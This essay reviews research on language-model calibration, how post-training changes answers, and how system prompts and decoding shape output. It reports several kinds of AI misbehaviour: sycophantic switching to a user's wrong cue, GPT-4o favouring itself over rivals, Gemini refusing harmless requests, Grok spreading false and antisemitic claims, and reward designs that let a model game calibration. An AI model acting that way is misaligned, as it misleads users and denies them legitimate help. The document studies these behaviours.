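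In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that base models would still make things up even if every falsehood were removed from their training text. Their main example is birthdays. Nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date from its training text can't work it out from a pattern.

The argument turns the language model into a classifier. Take a mixture of true statements and random false ones, half of each, and label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

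error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers / erroneous answers) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. The middle term is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training text and how often the model generates them. Log loss keeps δ small, because if δ were large, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would reduce the loss. So if true and false birthdays are hard to tell apart, a calibrated model has to produce false ones.

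"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates a minimum error rate for base models. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many others never appeared. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

A model could avoid all of these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly and δ would be large. On facts like these, a model that never makes an error must be miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala concluded in an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), that good predictors may need post-training to reduce errors of this kind.

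This proof uses a weak calibration condition, which a model that gives every possible string the same probability would satisfy. Such a model has learned nothing, so the inference from calibration to truth looks worse.

Kalai and colleagues separately argue that assistants still guess because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.1 points for guessing and zero for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess. Because this argument is about incentives, we can't infer from it how much of a particular assistant's overconfidence comes from the scoring.

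Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining is better. Answering is better only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

### Can later training restore calibration?

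Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks usually rewards only correct answers, which encourages guessing for the same reason. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

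The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could deliberately give wrong answers at 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated without any penalty. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss creates a similar problem even with the correctness term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero available for a certainly wrong answer at 0% confidence.

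Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested the results on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| Version | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
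| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model does badly here because the ECE is calculated from its *stated* confidence. These results therefore don't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured how often sampled answers agreed. The results also don't show that the new reward would restore that kind of agreement.

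Other researchers have worked directly on the probabilities. *CATTO* (2026) describes preference training that lowers ECE by 2.22% to 7.61% compared with DPO on familiar kinds of questions, without reducing accuracy. *DiCal* (2026) recalibrates a finished model's confidence without changing its weights. This can make the confidence scores more useful, but it does not add to the model's knowledge, and the paper cautions against treating calibrated confidence as a guarantee of correctness.

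The effect of reinforcement learning on calibration depends heavily on the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some published rewards are not proper scoring rules, so they don't necessarily encourage calibration. For example, a penalty could equal the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, scored as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time would then get an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% confidence but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the penalty would train it to be overconfident.

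Newer methods also address a difficulty that reasoning creates. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, whereas afterwards it can assess a particular answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to state both estimates. It scores the first against the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second against whether the accompanying answer is right. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best single-estimate method, and accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best.

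Calibration still weakens on unfamiliar material. The model that Damani and colleagues trained for calibration had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on, but 0.21 on the other datasets. Even on those datasets, its stated confidence was better calibrated than its base model's, so good calibration does not reliably show that a model is unaltered.

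## What does post-training change in a model's answers?

Post-training often makes a model somewhat less calibrated, but its purpose is to change which answers the model gives. For reinforcement learning with a penalty on change, the best possible result has an exact formula, so we can work out how it changes the model's answers to the Australia question.

### Reward and distance

If reward were the only goal, the model would put all its probability on whichever answer scores highest, including answers that score well only because the scoring rule has a flaw. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

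KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the new model's probability for answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The sum is zero when the two agree on every answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training then looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the price of moving.

To solve this, define π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute that for r(y) in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

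β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

If β is 0.5 and one city gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the imaginary base model's probability for the rewarded city is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, before all the probabilities are rescaled. For Canberra, 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 out of a new total of 3.56, so its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.83.

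| | Base model | Canberra rewarded | Sydney rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence from base | 0 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The model that learned the right answer ended up farther from the base model than the one that learned the popular mistake, because the base model gave Canberra a lower probability than the mistake, leaving it more room to rise. Measuring distortion by distance from the base model would therefore wrongly rank the model with the right answer as more distorted. A different distance measure wouldn't fix this, because comparing two sets of probabilities can't show that Canberra is Australia's capital.

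The formula also works in reverse. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, we can treat either of any two models as the reward-trained version of the other. If the Canberra-trained model is the reference and the reward subtracts one point for Canberra, the optimum is the base model, so the mathematics doesn't identify either model as the original.

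The formula limits this kind of training. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that model would never give stays at zero. Under a reward of 1, an answer with a probability of one in a million rises only to about seven in a million, and getting it to 50% would take a reward of about 6.9. Mild training of this kind therefore mostly promotes answers that were already fairly likely. But real training only approximates the optimum, and supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, often has no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

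### What the reward favours

The reward often comes from a reward model, a language model that developers have trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, and its predictions can be wrong.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers per feature and compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The models scored the list-formatted version higher 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose that version too.

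Part of the cause seems to be the training data. In a sample of the preference pairs behind these reward models, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators picked that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from this to favor lists even where they add nothing. So when an assistant answers a simple question with seven bullet points, the list may not reflect the facts or what anyone wanted.

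Reward models are also pretrained, because developers build them from existing language models. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships. An earlier comparison looked at two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The top answers were variants of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

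The same split appeared in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. The team trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing in the run they followed most closely. Runs with about 100,000 preference pairs or more largely removed it, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The answers were each one word long, and the team examined only a few kinds of value closely.

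A base model can influence the finished assistant twice, once as the starting point and once through the reward model that grades it. Pretraining can therefore shape the assistant's values as well as its knowledge, although the values are usually attributed to human raters. Two companies could buy the same ratings from the same people and still train their assistants toward different values.

### Following the user's cue

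Sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, is probably the most familiar complaint about post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, and had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. The cues included a user saying they have come to believe the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen the wrong letter.

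The table covers questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and, with the cue, either still answered correctly or switched to the suggested wrong answer. It gives the share of these questions on which the model switched.

| Model family | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 64.7% |
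| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 23.6% |

This looks like strong evidence that post-training makes models suggestible. Gupta and colleagues also measured the intermediate versions of OLMo 2 and found the largest jump at supervised fine-tuning, where the rate of switching rose from 5.3% to 57.7% of the questions the model had got right without the cue. Most of the change in this model therefore happened before any training on which of two answers people prefer, so the standard explanation, that raters reward flattery, can't directly account for that part of the change.

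But the base models' stable answers may not show much resistance to hints. These models got far fewer questions right to begin with. On one small set of questions, four of the five each had exactly 81 right answers and changed none of them, which is what we would see if all four gave the same letter every time, regardless of the question or the hint. Some of the jump probably comes from models learning to use the prompt at all, and Gupta and colleagues say their tests don't rule this out.

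In all five families, the post-trained model kept more right answers in the face of a misleading cue than its base version did. The post-trained Llama, for example, kept 6,733, while its base version kept 3,162. Post-training therefore made all five models better if the standard is the number of right answers given under pressure from the user, but it made four of them worse if the standard is the share of its right answers that a model abandons.

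Qwen is the exception, since its base model gave in more often than its assistant. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it, so the base model may have acquired this tendency from them. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but couldn't test it.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines whether post-training creates sycophancy or strengthens an existing tendency, by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment used the same wording for both versions and stated the wrong answer as a bare assertion, to avoid confusing the base model with "I" and "you". The parts of the network that carry a stated opinion forward were already active in the base model. In the post-trained model, the ten strongest of them had more than twice the effect (0.116 against 0.051),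 while the parts that retrieve the answer had hardly changed.

Gupta and colleagues likewise found a weak trace of the cue in most base models' internal activity and a much stronger one after post-training. In their data, though, the two traces pointed in almost unrelated directions. Amplification seems to explain much of the change for openly stated opinions, but for the other cues, such as the fake earlier turn, the base models showed almost no trace to amplify.

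### Political answers

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science. The base model tended to take on whatever voice the sentence suggested. It continued "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural, as if the civil liberties group were writing. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be a disaster for the American people. The post-trained model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments on each side.

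Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text, then scored each of the 84 sentences by its position along that direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253. The post-trained model's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide.

Tam then broke the activity down into thousands of smaller features and picked out five that respond to recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of the five were active in the base model on some of the 84 sentences, but all were at zero on every sentence in the post-trained model. When Tam boosted such a feature, the base model's text became partisan (it called diversity programmes "a joke"), but the post-trained model still gave balanced descriptions. Tam concludes that the post-trained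 model's neutrality masks partisan structure, which post-training disconnected from the output but did not remove.

Post-training clearly changed the text, but the claim that it left the underlying structure intact needs more support. Tam took the direction from the post-trained model and acknowledges that the base model's scores along it can't be read as properly partisan. Tam also cites the fact that boosting a feature moved both models' scores by the same amount, but this follows from arithmetic, since adding a fixed quantity to the activity always moves the score by a fixed amount. On an average sentence, only 18 of the 64 active features were the same in the two models, which is a lot of change for a structure said to be intact. The better evidence is that party can still be read from the post-trained model's activity, and that in Tam's earlier work, pushing hard along the whole direction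 made that model write partisan text.

The increase in neutral answers after post-training extends beyond Llama's open-ended replies. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built from politicians' social media posts, reports that neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in a Gemma model, from zero to 11.4% in a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% in a Qwen model.

Companies sometimes write this aim down. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, the company asks Claude to be even-handed by default and to avoid "offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. Businesses that build on Claude may change some of these defaults. "Default" here means the behaviour Anthropic trains for when nobody has asked for something else, not what the model would do without that training. If Tam's base model is any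 guide, it would then adopt the politics of the sentence just before its answer. Anthropic also concedes that its wider ethical aims for Claude are "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

When a test forces a model to pick a side, post-training can shift its answers in either direction. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, gave base models and assistants the same test. For each of 192 Swiss members of parliament, they showed the model 60 of the politician's answers to a voting-advice questionnaire and asked it to predict the answer to one more question. The bias score is the average probability the model gave to "yes" minus the share of politicians who answered yes, in percentage points.

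About 30% of the politicians had agreed that it is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated that share by 21.0 percentage points, predicting roughly 51%, while the post-trained version underestimated it by 26.5 points, predicting about 3%. On whether digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks, the base version underestimated agreement by 23.5 points, and the post-trained version was almost exactly right.

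Most of the other shifts were small or moderate, and the 70B model's average error, ignoring direction, barely changed (9.2 points before post-training and 9.4 after). The post-trained version was much better at predicting individual politicians' answers, getting 83.9% right against the base model's 54.5%. On the parenting question it got 70.1% right against 22.0%, apparently by predicting "no" for everyone. A user who wanted the likeliest answer for one politician would prefer the post-trained model, but either version would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how parliament divides on the parenting question.

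The Llama models in this test showed no consistent lean toward liberal or conservative answers, but *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises research in which base models were often fairly neutral and post-trained ones leaned left on economic and cultural questions. Tam suspects that forced-choice tests produce some of this lean, since a model can't answer that there are arguments on both sides. The measured effect of post-training on a model's politics therefore depends on the test.

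The effect of post-training also depends on the model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looks at situations where a cultural norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. Post-training shifted Llama's answers, and to a lesser extent Qwen's, toward the preference, while it shifted DeepSeek's and Mistral's toward the norm.

More consistently, post-trained models come across as nicer than people. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer social survey questions in the role of particular kinds of people and compared their answers with those of real respondents. The models leaned toward the kinder, safer or more socially approved answer, mostly by a small margin. Post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 leaned further this way than the base versions at four of the five sizes tested.

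When three models were told to play selfish people who tolerate harm, their answers on harm and social approval were still no lower than the human average. A chatbot's developer may have wanted this, but for a researcher who uses the model to simulate a population, it is a distortion relative to people's survey answers.

### Side effects of a change in style

Training that changes the form of a model's answers can also change their substance. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) describes training a Qwen model to give short, plain replies in Korean. The starting model already behaved like an assistant, with bullet points in 97.3% of its replies, so the study compares an assistant before and after further training, not a base model with an assistant. Fine-tuning on 519 examples cut the share of replies with bullet points to 0.6% and the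 median length from more than 1,300 characters to 152.

None of the training was about investment advice. But on the stricter of two automatic checks, the share of required risk warnings that the model gave unprompted fell from 27.6% to 6.1%. One such warning is that investors may lose their principal. Someone comparing the two versions might conclude that the company had trained the model to hide risks.

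Han tested whether warnings were missing simply because the replies were short, by telling both versions of the model how long their replies should be. At 100 or 200 characters the two versions did not detectably differ, and at 400 or 800 the gap was only 3 to 5 points. Short replies therefore accounted for most of the missing warnings. However, Han can't confirm from the stored records which version produced which of these replies.

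The second side effect was smaller. Han used 8,139 questions that describe a social situation without enough information to say who did what, so the right reply is that one can't tell. The starting model named somebody 18.6% of the time. Three training runs on the short replies raised this by an average of 0.8 points, though only one differed clearly from the starting model. Three runs on the same prompts with the original long replies lowered it by 1.5 points.

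The two sets of runs clearly differed, so the form of the training text mattered, but Han couldn't establish which feature of it was responsible. Cutting the long replies short gave a result between the two, and results from a short version that kept its hedges varied widely from run to run.

The number of stereotyped answers also rose and fell. Han breaks the share of all these questions that get a stereotyped answer into A × L, where A is the share the model answers and L is the share of its answers that fit the stereotype. Nearly all the change came from A. The model picked a person more or less often, but which person it picked didn't noticeably change. The stability of L doesn't prove that the model's underlying associations stayed the same, because the model answers different questions before and after training. But when A rises, a user sees more stereotypes, and a critic could easily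 mistake that for a change in the model's attitudes.

### A thin layer or a different model?

Many researchers think post-training makes only shallow changes to a model that pretraining has largely finished. Tam's literature review cites work in which safety training mainly altered the first few tokens of a reply, and other work in which preference training bypassed a model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. The formula for the optimum also supports this view, since it multiplies the probabilities the model already assigns.

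*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the most direct evidence for this view. They showed Llama 3 8B tweets in African American English, along with Standard American English versions of the same tweets, and measured which personality traits the model treated as more likely for each writer. The base model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English.

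Three methods of preference training, all using data meant to make models helpful and harmless, left the model's dialect associations mostly unchanged. The associations it showed when a prompt named a racial group changed more. The raters who produced the data were mostly judging other things, so perhaps nobody should have expected the dialect associations to change. But the result shows how a model can learn to give acceptable answers about race when a prompt mentions it and still answer as before when it doesn't.

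The opposing view is that post-training produces a different model. After one stage of training, Gupta and colleagues' OLMo model went from rarely following misleading cues to following them more than half the time. Li and colleagues' models seem to have lost part of the range of people they could imitate, which is hard to describe as a superficial change. Most of the features active in Tam's post-trained model were not active in the base model on the same sentence.

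I think the two sides are often measuring different things. A small change inside the network can have a large effect on its output, as when a few parts that carry opinions double in strength. A habit that is easy to undo can also affect every reply until someone undoes it. The evidence fits the view that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built, but changes some behaviours drastically (neutrality, formatting, response to cues) and others hardly at all (associations with dialect). How deeply post-training changes a model therefore has to be determined separately for each behaviour.

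However thin the layer added by post-training is, the base model under it still has many voices and doesn't provide an unaltered answer. The thinness does affect security, because if post-training only disconnects a behaviour, a later fine-tune or a user who knows which prompts to try may be able to reconnect it.

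## Do the system prompt and the sampling rule leave a default answer?

Once post-training ends, the weights stay the same, but the company running a chatbot still chooses the system prompt and the decoding rule. Leaving the system prompt empty and printing the model's most probable reply gives a useful answer for comparison, but not an unaltered one. An empty prompt is still a particular input, and printing the most probable reply is only one of several ways to turn the same probabilities into text.

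### Leaving the system prompt empty

Without a system prompt, the model still receives the user's question inside a chat template. In the calibration tests described earlier, switching from plain text to the template alone made models more overconfident. The question also has to be in some language, and a model that learned from different accounts of China's government in Chinese and English may answer differently in each.

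Usama and Chang (2026) provide the best evidence for a stable default in *The System Prompt Illusion*. They ran 17 assistants on 100 questions, with no system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts. They compared each network layer's activity with and without the prompt, and counted the layer as altered if a similarity score fell below 0.95, where 1 means the patterns match. In the 14 smaller models, minimal prompts altered 4.9% of layers on average, while personas such as a Shakespearean actor or a grumpy old man altered 50.3%. By this measure, having no system prompt is usually close to having a minimal one.

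Usama and Chang used each model's official chat template throughout, so their baseline includes whatever the template contributes. A stable baseline can still be wrong or one-sided. Similar activity inside the network doesn't guarantee the same answer, and a single bland line in the prompt can greatly affect the answer if the question depends on it.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found such a line by accident. They gave chatbots a list of good and bad words and had them pair each word with one of two model names. A score of 1 means that a chatbot matched its own name with all the good words and its rival's with all the bad ones, and 0.5 means no preference. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface that lets other programs use the model:

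| How the team ran GPT-4o | Preference for GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Website | 0.98 |
| API, no system prompt | 0.53 |
| API, one line saying it is ChatGPT | 0.94 |
| API, one line saying it is Gemini | 0.00 |

If the standard is even-handedness between companies, the version with no system prompt did best, but it seems to have been even-handed only because it had no instruction about which company's side to take. When the team asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0. When they replaced the model names with pronouns such as "me" and "them", GPT-4o strongly favoured "me" without any system prompt, so the preference was already in the weights and the empty prompt had hidden it.

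If an empty prompt doesn't make a model neutral, a company could instruct it to be neutral. Lehr and colleagues tested this on more practical tasks, such as rating a job candidate who had praised one chatbot and dismissed another. The models' ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time without an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", and 64.9% of the time with it. The team reran only six of the twelve versions of these tasks with the instruction, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable, but the bias was unchanged in five of the six. The bias was often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

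Telling the model to be unbiased did very little to make its ratings neutral. Lehr and colleagues argue that a model merely playing the part of ChatGPT would have switched to playing a neutral judge, but such a model could obey both instructions by playing a ChatGPT that considers itself unbiased.

### How much the wording matters

Cox and colleagues cite work in which changing capital letters to lowercase, or altering the spaces between parts of a prompt, changed models' responses dramatically. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, by Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), measures the effect of rewording a single sentence. ("Default" in the title means an option that somebody has filled in beforehand, not a model's usual answer.)

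Seven models played a game in which each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. In some runs, the instructions showed a number already filled in. When that number was 18, Llama 3.3 gave it a probability of 0.99 if the next sentence described it as pre-selected but changeable. The probability fell to 0.00 if the sentence described it as the number "shown by default", with an instruction to select whatever number the model preferred. Both sentences leave the choice open, and a person writing the instructions might use either without considering the difference.

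Averaged across all the models and six different numbers, filling in a number raised its probability by 0.42 to 0.70, depending on the wording. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model is playing. The averages don't establish this, because the results for individual models and numbers had a standard deviation of about 0.4 around each average, more than the largest gap between two wordings. For example, GPT-5.4 nano still gave 18 a probability of 0.96 under the wording that reduced Llama's probability to zero. The effect seems to depend on the combination of model and wording.

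The comparison version in this study had no number filled in, but its system prompt told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural experiment and should reply with only its choice. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the filled-in number, but the result doesn't show what the models choose when nobody has prompted them.

Averaging over wordings, as Ceron and colleagues did with political statements, also means deciding how much weight to give each wording. Cox and colleagues treat the equal-weight average over all paraphrases of a question as the model's true distribution of answers. Suppose the imaginary model gives Canberra a probability of 0.4 under one wording and 0.8 under another. The equal-weight average is 0.6, but if nine out of ten users choose the first wording, the model will answer "Canberra" 44% of the time.

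### What an instruction changes

An instruction can make a model do something more readily without improving its judgement about when to do it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this with 72 system prompts, 13 models, and a mixture of safe and unsafe requests. They used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people detect a signal from how willing they are to report one:

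d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both.

Prompts that emphasised refusing gave an average c of 0.30, and prompts that emphasised answering gave 0.55, with a difference in the same direction in all 13 models. The effect on d′ was much smaller, and its direction varied between models. If d′ is held at 2.3, roughly the middle of the reported range, a model told to prioritise refusing turns down 80% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, while a model told to prioritise answering turns down 72% and 4%. The three most advanced models were each tested on at most 30 of the requests, so the finding is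 more secure for the open-weight models.

A model with no system prompt also has a value of c, set by its training. Deleting an instruction to be cautious restores that value, but it is no more neutral than any other. To decide whether the instruction distorted the model's behaviour, we would need to say how many refusals of safe requests are acceptable for each unsafe request refused.

### Gemini and Grok

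In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people because some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. Google's public explanation doesn't confirm the common account that a hidden instruction caused this by adding diversity to users' requests. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Michigan Public (2024) also reported that Google blamed a "fine-tuning" error. "Tuning" could mean training, an added instruction or both, so Google's explanation doesn't establish which part of the system was responsible.

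Google stated the standard it had missed. A request for a picture of football players should produce a range of people, but a request for people in a particular historical setting should produce what the user asked for. By that standard, the same adjustment improved some images and distorted others.

The role of the system prompt is much clearer for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X. Three times in 2025, xAI blamed Grok's behavior on changes to its instructions. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the first change, in February, briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder said an employee had made the change without approval.

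On 14 May, someone made another unauthorised change, which xAI said "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted by IT-Online). Grok spread false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that the claims appeared in replies to unrelated questions.

In July, Grok made antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed outdated instructions that had got into the system prompt, not the underlying model, The Decoder reported. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had run "multiple ablations", tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and had identified three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third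 told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these instructions together led Grok to reinforce users' existing leanings, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that sells the underlying model. xAI's statement gave no figures from the ablations. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so even if removing them stopped the behaviour, it must also have depended on the posts Grok was answering and on how Grok had been trained to respond to such instructions. Another company's model might have responded to the same lines with mild sarcasm.

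### Why prompt effects are easy to demonstrate

xAI could run these tests within days because a system prompt doesn't change the weights. Anyone with access to the model and the text of an instruction can ask the same questions with and without it. If the answers differ by more than they would between repeated runs, the instruction caused the difference. Testing the effect of training takes a second set of weights. If Google's "tuning" of Gemini changed the weights, outsiders had no way to undo it and look.

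The New York Times ran a test like this on Grok, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under a prompt from May, Grok did not pick either side. Under a July prompt with an instruction to be "politically incorrect", its answer was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

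FlowingData (2025), quoting the Times, reports that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved right, particularly on the government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. An instruction can therefore cause a large shift that isn't quite the one its writer wanted. The Decoder gives a less complete account, presenting the results as a systematic push to the right.

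The Times also tested Unprompted Grok, a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the system prompt caused much of the public version's slant. But Unprompted Grok is not an unaltered model, because xAI had still trained it to act as an assistant. Its resemblance to ChatGPT and Gemini is weak evidence of neutrality, because those models were trained in similar ways and could share a slant.

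The main obstacle for outsiders is getting the actual system prompt. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI added a line to the published version telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's statement also blamed a line about offending people who are politically correct, but Willison found that this line didn't appear in the history of the published prompts. Anyone who tested Grok with the published text would therefore have missed one of the instructions xAI blamed. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

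### From probabilities to words

Even with the weights and the whole input fixed, the program still has to choose words. For each possible next token i, the model produces a score z(i), and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the *temperature*, which the operator sets. At T = 1, the probabilities for the Australia question are the ones used so far (0.5 for Sydney, 0.4 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne). Changing T has the same effect as raising each of these to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, for example, we square them to get 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, then divide by their total, 0.42, to get 0.60 for Sydney, 0.38 for Canberra and 0.02 for Melbourne.

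The formula doesn't work at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. At that setting, programs instead take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Another common rule, *top-p sampling*, ranks the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 and draws a token from the group. With p = 0.8, Sydney's probability of 0.5 is too low on its own, but Sydney and Canberra together reach 0.9, so the rule drops Melbourne.

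| Decoding rule | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

Top-p matters more in long replies, where unlikely tokens have many chances to appear. If 1% of the probability at each step belongs to tokens that make no sense, a reply of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of including at least one. An operator who uses top-p to exclude these tokens changes the model's output, but hardly any users would object.

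Lin argues that low temperatures and long, cautious system prompts help create the familiar "assistant voice" and that neither is intrinsic to the model.

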